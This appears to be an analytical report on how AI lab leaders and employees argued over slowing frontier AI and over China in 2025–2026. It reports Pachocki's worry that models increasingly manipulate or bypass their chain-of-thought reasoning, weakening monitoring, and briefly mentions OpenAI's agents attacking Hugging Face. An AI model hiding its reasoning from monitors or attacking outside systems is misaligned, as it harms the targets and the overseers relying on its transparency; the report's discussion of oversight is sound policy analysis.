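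But Altman's offer of access would do little to persuade China. A country with no frontier lab might change its policies to get the best American models, but China would gain less because it has labs that Altman himself places near the frontier. It would probably need another reason to join, such as a shared fear of losing control of AI or relief from chip controls. Altman's proposal, as SiliconANGLE reports it, doesn't include that relief.

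### Pachocki's reasons for slowing down

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September 2026, six days before Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and that the next few years could bring jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones. He thinks nobody is prepared for this.

His most specific worry is about monitoring. A reasoning model writes out its thinking, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI rewards the model for good results but tries not to reward or punish the thinking itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. Researchers can then read the plan. Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this less and less, for several reasons:

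- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line it wants to keep around the reasoning.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Newer models can do more without writing anything down.

He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share a set of safety tests they must pass before continuing. He wants governments to make such tests compulsory, with auditors, public agencies or international bodies enforcing them. He also thinks governments should make international coordination a top priority.

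Pachocki takes the case for speed seriously. He thinks the strongest argument is that defenders need powerful AI to protect computer systems against attacks by other AI, and have only a short time to fix the most important systems. But he rejects this as an excuse for recklessness, and says racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes.

The essay doesn't mention China. Pachocki fears agents that pursue their own goals, people who misuse AI and whoever gains control of very large computers, and he doesn't distinguish between countries. But one of his technical claims supports Amodei's position. Pachocki says that progress comes mainly from computing power, and that better algorithms also tend to come from those who have a lot of it. If so, a country short of chips should fall behind in ideas as well as in the size of its models. This doesn't resolve Altman's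 doubt about whether the controls actually keep chips from China, but it makes the question more important.

He says OpenAI still directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, despite his worries about it, because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that the field as a whole shouldn't greatly accelerate AI research. A company in that position needs an agreement with its competitors. Some of them are Chinese, so it is odd that he never says which countries he has in mind.

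### What Altman said from September onwards

Altman had begun to change his public position before Amodei's essay came out. By 11 September he had told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, perhaps with other labs, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Days earlier a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing.

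After the essay appeared, Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier" (Republic World, *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*). He promised to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had. He also welcomed a federal framework for safety, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He and Amodei may not disagree much on this, since Amodei wants an exemption so that companies can agree on limits together, and OpenAI doesn't need one to admit evaluators or pause its own training.

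Both men wanted China to slow down too, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). They had a chance to say so in front of Chinese diplomats when they briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day before Xi's talks with Trump at the White House. Neither named China in the remarks that news agencies quoted.

Altman said that countries "who compete and don't always like each other very much" had come together before over a powerful new technology and should do so again, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He warned that humanity could lose control of the future to AI. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reported that he also said no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone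 else. Taken literally, this applies to the United States as much as to China, whereas in 2024 he had wanted the American vision to prevail.

Amodei asked for more specific measures: agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better evaluation and verification, and a system for reporting serious accidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The first two are the lowest rungs of the ladder in his September essay. His requests didn't include chip controls, which take up much of his writing. He also told the Council that countries must put aside their differences, and that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to release each new system safely.

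Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, described a case that doesn't fit Altman's two versions of AI. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July, it defended itself with a Chinese model because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). Fewer restrictions could help an attacker too, so the case doesn't clearly favour Chinese openness, but it does show that a model's nationality is a poor guide to who it will make safer.

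In OpenAI's newest statement, a post published on 30 November called *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become. These limits could rise as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and at the first threshold the main test would be whether people could still monitor the model. Altman wrote on X that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

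OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The score is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the words that actually come next, and models with lower scores tend to be more capable. Pachocki had called for shared measures of progress eight days earlier, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, and OpenAI decided to publish its own perplexity figures over time. Scores can be compared fairly only if every developer uses the same text and calculation method, so even this simple measure would require cooperation.

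The November post doesn't name China either. Altman and Brockman say that developers must keep competing "commercially and nationally" while they work out common standards, and that shared standards prevent cautious companies from losing out. But standards that cover only American companies wouldn't protect them from Chinese competitors. Amodei addresses this problem in his November essay and accepts losing some of the lead in exchange for safety. Altman and Brockman say only that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Taken literally, that promise would hold even if China went ahead, though they don't say so.

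### The charge that China was a sales pitch

Some critics think OpenAI invoked China to get public money and avoid regulation. Transformer makes the most detailed case, and Goldman and Forlini add to the record:

- 2017: Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete, according to the *New Yorker*. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".
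- January 2025: Altman was among the technology executives who each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.
- March 2025: OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the White House and tied every proposal to it.
- May 2025: Altman warned the Senate against rules that would slow American companies. In 2023 he had asked Congress for a federal agency to license powerful models, and had talked about safety dozens of times. This time he barely mentioned it.
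- August 2025: Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC, a fund that can spend without limit on elections. It raised more than $100 million to back candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".
- January 2026: Brockman became one of Trump's biggest donors with a $26 million gift to the MAGA Inc. super PAC.

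Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, but its article also criticises Amodei's use of the race. The record leaves little doubt that OpenAI used China to argue for things it wanted anyway. A race does give a reason for some of them, since a country that can't build data centres will struggle to compete in AI. But looser copyright rules would have saved OpenAI money and legal trouble even if China had no AI industry.

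The record shows more about what OpenAI asked for than what it got, and Transformer doesn't report that the company ever received the billions Altman wanted in 2017. The record also doesn't show that Altman disbelieved his own warnings. The 2017 story comes closest, because he made a factual claim about a secret Chinese programme, but the assessment of that claim comes from one unnamed official.

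OpenAI's best reply is that it opposed burdens on ordinary AI and now wants strict rules for something far more dangerous. Its *AI progress and recommendations* says that AI at about today's level should face little extra regulation and no patchwork of 50 state laws, and treats superintelligence as a separate problem. By May 2026 OpenAI wanted the government to require safety tests of the most advanced models, while the Trump administration was preparing a voluntary scheme. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) praised the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard. On 9 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

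Self-interest may explain much of this. National rules might save OpenAI from following a different law in each state. OpenAI might also prefer fixed rules to sudden orders. In June the government had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol.

The sacrifices are harder to explain this way. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and it says it won't go public this year while its safety work continues. Brockman said the company had also halted a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. And in July, OpenAI opposed a ban on Chinese open models, although supporting it could have helped to shut out those competitors.

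The charge of opportunism therefore fits OpenAI's lobbying in 2025 better than its conduct in late 2026. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said at the Security Council that governments shouldn't accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, because the companies' own choices created the race. His criticism applies to both periods.

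### Whether OpenAI changed its mind about China

OpenAI seems to have changed its view mostly because of the danger of the models. Altman hasn't said that China has become more trustworthy or less capable. If anything, he rated its companies more highly in February 2026 than when he spoke to the Senate. The reasons he and Pachocki give for slowing down are that AI is beginning to improve itself and that researchers are losing their ability to monitor it. Those reasons would apply equally if no Chinese lab existed.

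The attack on Hugging Face can't account for the whole change, because Lehane and Altman were already proposing an international body in May and June, before the attack. OpenAI's position on China changed earlier and less sharply than its position on speed. In 2025 it presented the United States and China as competitors with incompatible systems. A year later it wanted China inside an institution led by the United States, and by September Altman wanted Trump and Xi to make a deal directly.

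Because Altman's change of position rests on the danger of the models rather than on trust in Beijing, it should survive a Chinese spying scandal or broken promise. It might not last if OpenAI becomes confident that it can monitor its models again. OpenAI would then lose its main reason for slowing down, and it could still make most of the case it made in 2025 for building faster.

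## Google DeepMind's case for international coordination

Hassabis thinks rules for AI have to be international because people almost anywhere can use a model once it exists, and a lab that accepts limits in one country still has to compete with labs in countries that have none. He also thinks racing makes it harder to make AI safe. At Davos in January 2026, he called safety a "very tractable problem" if researchers have time and can work together, according to Digital Watch's transcript, but he worried that they would get neither because separate projects would be racing each other.

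Amodei and Altman now accept most of this. But Amodei would use a lead over China to gain time, while Hassabis wants every frontier lab, including the Chinese ones, to follow the same rules. For about a year and a half, he called for this without explaining how to achieve it.

### Paris and London

In Paris for an international AI summit in February 2025, Hassabis told Axios that AI rules only work when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder. "Just look at climate," he said. China was among 58 countries that signed the summit's call for closer coordination, but the United States and Britain refused to sign, according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’*.

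At a festival in London that June, he added that many countries now do AI research or host data centres, so one country's rules would miss much of the work. He still thought cooperation looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context".

His argument fits some rules better than others. A limit on the speed of development needs all the leading competitors to take part, since any lab that ignores it gains on the rest. A safety test can help even if only one country requires it. If the United States stopped its own companies from releasing a dangerous model, people elsewhere would be safer too, even if their governments tested nothing. But a country's tests of its own models can't stop criminals there from downloading an open-weight model published by a foreign lab. So worldwide agreement matters a great deal for a slowdown or for open models, and less for the closed models that the leading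 American companies mostly sell.

### A CERN for the last steps to AGI

Hassabis has long hoped that researchers would finish AGI together, in a collaboration like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly and scientists from all over the world use. In January 2026 he said that "all the best minds in the world" would take the final steps, and that philosophers, economists and social scientists would help work out what people want from the technology. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the remarks from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

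He has also suggested pairing this laboratory with an inspectorate, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to watch for dangerous projects outside the shared one. Altman has invoked the same agency.

Chinese institutes take part in CERN's experiments, and China belongs to the IAEA, so neither comparison suggests a group limited to democracies. Including China in a CERN for AI would remove much of the reason to race, since everyone would get the results together. Without China, the project would look much like Amodei's alliance of democracies, with Chinese labs still racing outside it.

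Persuading companies and governments to join would be difficult. Physicists at CERN can share their findings because little of what they find is worth much money or offers an early military advantage. AI companies would have to pool their most valuable research. The US and Chinese governments would each worry that the other would learn what it could and then finish the work alone. That worry would grow as AGI got closer, which is when Hassabis wants the sharing to begin.

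The inspectorate would have to calm this fear, and the IAEA is an awkward model for it. The IAEA's compulsory inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI inspectorate under the same rules would have the least access to these two countries, where inspections matter most.

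### Davos, and a pause if everyone joined

At Davos, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might help society get AI right, but it "would require some coordination that is hard". Amodei replied that he preferred Hassabis's timeline, which put AGI some years later than his own. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, told Amodei he could just slow down, Amodei said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was confident the two of them could work that out.

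Amodei wanted to take China out of the race and then make a deal with Hassabis, while Hassabis wanted an understanding that included China and set minimum safety standards for releasing models. Digital Watch reported in its summary of the session that both men called for limits on chip sales, but in the transcript only Amodei does, and Hassabis doesn't address the subject.

Each plan had a weakness. Chip controls might slow Chinese labs, but Amodei would still have had to worry about those labs unless the controls worked extremely well. Hassabis gave no reason why the Chinese government would agree to his standards. Minton Beddoes thought an organisation like CERN was "a million years from where we are".

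The same week, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause too. "I think so," he said. But he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

Wright points out that Hassabis's answer was easy to give, since nobody expects all the other players to agree soon. The answer required nothing of Google, but it does show that universal agreement would change what Hassabis advocates. Chang asked him only about a temporary pause, so, like Amodei, he hasn't said whether he would want an indefinite one.

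Hassabis's "no use" is too strong, though. If Chinese labs are months behind, a Western pause of a few months would delay the most dangerous models by about that long. The West would lose its lead, so Hassabis could fairly make the weaker claim that the delay would be too short or not worth that loss.

By April 2026 he sounded less sure of his own influence. He told a London audience that he was "only one actor", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese labs, according to *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026). He still wanted countries to coordinate more on safety, and still thought geopolitics made that very hard.

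### A standards body that starts in the United States

On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed an American body to test frontier models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

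AI companies would probably provide most of the new body's funding, which would need to cover first-rate researchers and large tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Hassabis wants most board members to be independent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The body would set the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier models. Labs would voluntarily submit their frontier models up to 30 days before release, for tests of what the models could do in cyberattacks and biology and whether they deceived people or got round safeguards. The body would update the tests, perhaps every three months, and eventually write tests the labs hadn't seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests proved reliable, every frontier model would have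 to pass them before being deployed in the United States, including open models and models from other countries. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

Hassabis wants to start in the United States because of its "economic and technical standing". An American rule would cover most of the frontier at once, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies. He also had an opening because the government, after forcing Anthropic's models off the market in June, spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis told Axios this was "a bit of a wake-up call". He thought that within 18 months dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities could be in open models that no government could control.

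Hassabis gives much less detail about international coordination than about the American effort. He writes that the American effort would be "a strong starting point" for shared standards and would ideally spur other countries to reach a consensus. He doesn't say which countries would negotiate the standards, or whether China would have a say in tests that its labs had to pass.

Readers could therefore interpret the plan in opposite ways. In *AI*, on her leadership blog, Kellerman called it "entirely American" and thought Hassabis had decided that starting in one country was better than not starting at all. In China, 界面新闻's *诺贝尔奖得主德米斯·哈萨比斯呼吁就人工智能发展制定国际准则* (2026) presented it as a call for unified international rules, which is the plan's goal rather than the first step Kellerman describes. Hassabis, who had said in February 2025 that rules must be international to work, was now asking one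 country to go first and hoping that others would follow.

### When it could order a slowdown

The essay mentions slowing down in only half a sentence. It says that if the danger became serious enough, the body could do more, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". Hassabis doesn't say who would decide, what evidence they would need or what would happen to a lab that refused.

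The slowdown described in July would require only the frontier labs to take part, a looser condition than the one he gave Chang in January, when he said a pause would need the whole world. That group might still include Chinese labs, since any lab whose models met the benchmarks would count as a frontier lab. But an American body could coordinate the American labs without the Chinese ones, and federal oversight might ease the antitrust problem that worries Amodei.

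A bigger problem is that the body's main power would be over release. It could keep a model off the American market, but a slowdown has to limit what labs train and use internally. Recursive self-improvement could advance far before any release, because a lab could use an untested model for months to build its successor, and Hassabis's 30-day review would begin only when the lab wanted to sell something. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside companies would address this danger better because they would watch training as it happened.

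Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, similarly argues that a state building a powerful model for its army doesn't need American customers, so the threat of losing them wouldn't affect it. Kahn also doubts that FINRA is a good example to copy. After FINRA gained the power to label brokerages as high-risk, it labelled none in the first year, though one consulting firm counted at least 13 that deserved it. Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted a clear timetable for making them compulsory.

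### Why Chinese labs might accept the tests and Beijing might not

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* objects that China has no clear reason to follow an American body. It says the only motive Hassabis offers foreign companies is access to the American market. In fact, he also offers the prestige of counting as a frontier lab, but Moonshot seems unlikely to need an American certificate for that after Kimi K3.

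The answer depends on whether "China" means its companies or its government. A Chinese company that wants American customers has a reason to submit its models. Kahn compares the possible result with drug safety, where many countries rely in practice on the American regulator's decisions. American authorities would also have some influence over open models, because although they couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing one, they could stop American cloud companies from hosting it. Those companies have wanted to host Chinese models. Microsoft made DeepSeek's R1 available through Azure, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

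Giving the testers early access would also be a smaller concession for a developer that publishes its weights. If a Chinese company planned to publish a model a month later, American national laboratories could download it then anyway, whereas handing them a model it meant to keep secret would be a serious step.

But Washington has made the reward smaller. In October it ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them, citing supply chain and data security risks. Passing a safety test wouldn't remove those objections. If Chinese companies expect Washington to exclude them however their models score, they have little reason to take the test. Hassabis's plan would work better if Washington promised to allow the sale of any model that passed, but it would then give up some freedom to exclude Chinese products on other grounds.

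The Chinese government has much less reason to accept the body, which would answer to the US government and run some of its tests with help from American security agencies. If the body called for a slowdown, China would have to trust that the danger was real and that the Americans weren't protecting their lead. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, has urged countries not to form closed blocs in AI governance, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*. The Chinese government would prefer a global organisation it designed itself.

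So the objection is strongest against the part of the plan that could slow the race. Market access might persuade some Chinese companies to take safety tests, but it can't make the Chinese government limit its own development. Such limits would need a separate agreement whose rules China helped to write.

### What happened to the plan

In July it looked as if the United States might take the first step. Altman called the proposal "thoughtful", and Musk thought it a good starting point. Even Sacks, who usually opposes anything like a licence for AI, saw merit in it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, industry and government could soon agree on a body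 like FINRA. Hassabis hoped such a body would be running by the end of the year.

*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had reportedly advised Trump against the idea. Two weeks later Trump chose the voluntary accord, which fits on a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "self-policing". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation.

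The accord includes some of Hassabis's ideas, such as outside checks, but not the compulsory test before release. Without that test, his plan provides no leverage over foreign labs, because an audit that American companies arrange for themselves gives Moonshot no reason to change anything.

Hassabis has continued to seek cooperation with governments. On 1 December he backed a statement by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who had warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human instruction. Hassabis called for human oversight and safety standards that keep up with the technology, and said he looked forward to working with governments, according to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 to reach a deal on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).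 Because China and the United States both belong to the G20, this approach would include China from the start, but it would also need the agreement of the US president, who opposed global AI rules last month.

### Closer to the others than he sounds

Hassabis's position is closer to Amodei's and Altman's than his tone suggests. On 4 February 2025, the week before the Paris summit, he and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, published a post about Google's new AI principles. The new principles dropped a 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Hassabis and Manyika described a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development".

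Like Amodei, Hassabis can want democracies to lead and still want rules that cover everyone. But the post makes it hard to describe him as the leader who rejects the race. Days before he warned Axios about the dangers of racing, he had endorsed the main premise of the case for staying ahead, that democracies should lead, and his company had given itself more freedom to work for armed forces.

The July essay never mentions China, and it is also less neutral than its call for international standards might suggest. By then all three leaders wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei preferred a government agency that could block unsafe models, like the US aviation regulator, so he and Hassabis differed mainly over who should hold the power.

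In September, Hassabis said Amodei's essay pointed towards the "right path forward", Business Standard reported. He didn't say whether he accepted Amodei's conditions for dealing with China, such as chip restrictions, so his praise may not extend to them. But if he thought chip controls would wreck the cooperation he wants, he had an obvious chance to say so.

Amodei and Hassabis still differ on what has to come before an agreement. Amodei wants the US to widen its lead, while Hassabis wants working safety tests that other countries might then adopt. Hassabis's plan doesn't depend on the size of the American lead, and it has one advantage over Amodei's, since the tests would be useful even if China never joined. But Hassabis has less to say about what would make China join.

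### Whether Google's business explains the tone

Google could benefit from a slowdown because it has been behind its rivals. Kahn notes that in July it was late with its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which had done poorly on some coding tests. Hassabis published his essay the same week that Bloomberg reported the delay. Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026) described Google in August as trying to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

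Hassabis's views haven't changed with Google's competitive position. He called for international rules in early 2025, when many people thought Google was lagging behind OpenAI. At Davos a year later, he said that Google had got back to the top of the leaderboards, and he still wanted a slower pace. He also said that week that he would support a pause, which would have kept Google in a good position. The timing of the July publication looks bad because the delay to Gemini may have made it convenient. But the trouble over Anthropic's models also made July a convenient time to publish, and Hassabis had been briefing officials on the plan for months.

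Google's commercial interests may explain more about what Hassabis leaves out. Google has a huge advertising business, so it had less need than OpenAI to use China as an argument for public support. It also has little obvious reason to oppose chip controls. It designs its own AI chips and withdrew its search engine from mainland China in 2010, so it has less to lose there than Nvidia does. Google plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (Bonk, 2026). If the controls protect American labs from Chinese competition, Google would benefit through both its own lab and that investment, whether or not Hassabis argues for them.

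The standards body could help Google too. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned companies against using safety to lobby for rules that form a "moat" against competitors. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would protect most start-ups from such rules, but it would not cover Chinese labs at the frontier, which compete hard on price. Global Times reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs $3.96 per million output tokens (the fragments of words that models process), compared with $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If models like DeepSeek's stayed out of the tests, or failed them, American companies would face less pressure to cut their prices.

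Hassabis may simply take a softer tone because he believes what he says. He kept DeepMind in London after Google bought it, and told the audience there in April that the people making AI shouldn't all come from "20 square miles" of the United States. That outlook makes him less likely to describe AI as an American contest with China. But he is still competitive. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, he responded, "This is war", according to Ahmed.

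Hassabis also has less direct control over what Google does than he had at Davos. In August he became chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. That may make it harder for him to get Google to match the safety delays at Anthropic and OpenAI.

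## Dissent from researchers at the labs

Researchers at the labs have criticised the race for several reasons. The largest group wants the US government to prepare for a slowdown that would apply to everyone, which Anthropic and OpenAI say they want too. Other researchers think the companies are taking an unacceptable risk whatever China does. At least one left partly because of how his company talked about China. Several former employees have developed policies of their own, and one wanted the United States to race harder.

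### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the frontier labs published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. It adds that society may need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together.

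The signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they leave open whether anyone should use those tools. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

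A copy of the first day's list, posted online in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and the other 18 came from smaller or less involved companies. About a quarter signed anonymously. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the total had reached 1,324 by the start of August. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the letter, later put it at about 1,337.

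Many of the signatories were senior:

- **Anthropic:** Amodei and his co-founders Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann.
- **OpenAI:** Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer.
- **Google DeepMind:** Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment.
- **Meta:** Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist.

Altman and Hassabis are not among the prominent names on the letter, but Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

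Anthropic employees who signed the letter were agreeing with the head of their company. Signing was closer to dissent at Google and Meta, which hadn't endorsed the letter. Swante Scholz of Google wrote next to his signature, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", and said those dynamics made a catastrophe much more likely.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz calls the employees' letter the most important open letter in years. He thinks it got so many signatures because it separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, avoided the word "pause", and didn't spell out how bad things could get, so people who disagreed on these points could still sign.

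Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thinks the letter conceded too much to get signatures. The letter opens by saying that AI could bring a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares says experts are arguing about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. Mowshowitz finds parts of this criticism too harsh, though he wishes the opening were stronger. Soares is right that the letter leaves out this disagreement, but a blunter letter would probably have lost some of the chief scientists, whose names made it hard for Washington to dismiss.

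### What the signatories think about China

The letter doesn't name China. It doesn't say whether China would have to take part, what the United States should do if China refused, or whether chip controls would help. Amodei could therefore sign it while asking for tighter controls, and a colleague who thought the controls were a mistake could sign it too.

Some of the signatories discuss China in their public comments, and their views differ. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thinks American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China is the much larger threat. He compares such a race to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists went ahead with a test explosion although they had worried about igniting the atmosphere. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, is more hopeful. He writes that China has shown a desire to collaborate on safety, and adds,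 "let's work with them".

Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance. He would accept only a slowdown that was international, enforceable and designed so that countries outside it couldn't gain. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and that "no nation will win" a race to the bottom.

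Jeff Klingner, a senior software engineer at Google, says coordination will become possible once people in China, the United States and the various labs all see that the others want to slow down too. Whether he is right depends on each side's incentives. Axios calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If so, learning that a rival wants to slow down wouldn't help much, because both sides would still be tempted to cheat. But each side may prefer to go slowly as long as the other does, and be racing only because it expects the other to race. In that case, good information about what the other side wants could be enough, or nearly enough, to make coordination possible.

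The letter supplied half of that information. Clark says its senior support came from the major Western labs, so Beijing learned something about what American engineers want, but Washington learned nothing new about engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot. A similar letter from employees of Chinese labs would be an easy way to test Klingner's idea, if they felt free to sign it.

### Whether pacing means slowing down alone

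The usual objection to a slowdown is that only the United States would slow down. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear this would give the lead to China, whose open-weight models are closing the gap. A slowdown would also be expensive, since roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to hopes for AI.

The letter calls for an international effort because of the pressure against slowing down alone. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic, who signed it, wrote in his comment, "We can't do this unless everyone does." It is therefore hard to argue that the signatories asked for unilateral restraint.

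A stronger version of the objection, though, is that Washington has power over American companies and very little over Chinese ones, so the first effective tools would work on American labs. An evaluator based at OpenAI can check what OpenAI is doing but nothing in Beijing. After a bad accident, Congress might well use whatever means it had to slow the only companies it could reach. This worry is more than theoretical, because Amodei, in his second essay on pacing at the end of November, asked for a US law that would slow American developers before China had any similar limit.

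Two signatories offer a partial reply. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thinks that pacing could do more harm than good, but that if governments are going to try it, they should plan it first. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, likewise says that nobody can safely invent such a system in the middle of a crisis. This is a good point, since a frightened Congress without a plan would probably still restrict American labs, only more clumsily. Some of the tools would also be useful abroad. A reliable way to tell from outside what a data centre is training would help more in negotiating with China than in inspecting OpenAI, because Washington could simply order OpenAI to allow an inspection.

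Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warns that even if every country joined, rules that covered only public models could lead developers to move their most advanced work into private systems. Governments would then slow access to AI without slowing development at the frontier. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worries that many plans for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. Neither thinks his concern is a reason to do nothing, and both signed.

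### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed the letter as an Anthropic employee. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He complained that the two companies were more focused on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Fortune (2026) added as background that both are also trying to outpace Chinese developers.

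Amodei said at Davos that he thought he and Hassabis could work things out between them if chip controls took China out of the race. But if Coxon is right that rivalry between American companies is already enough to make them reckless, removing Chinese companies would leave much of the problem in place.

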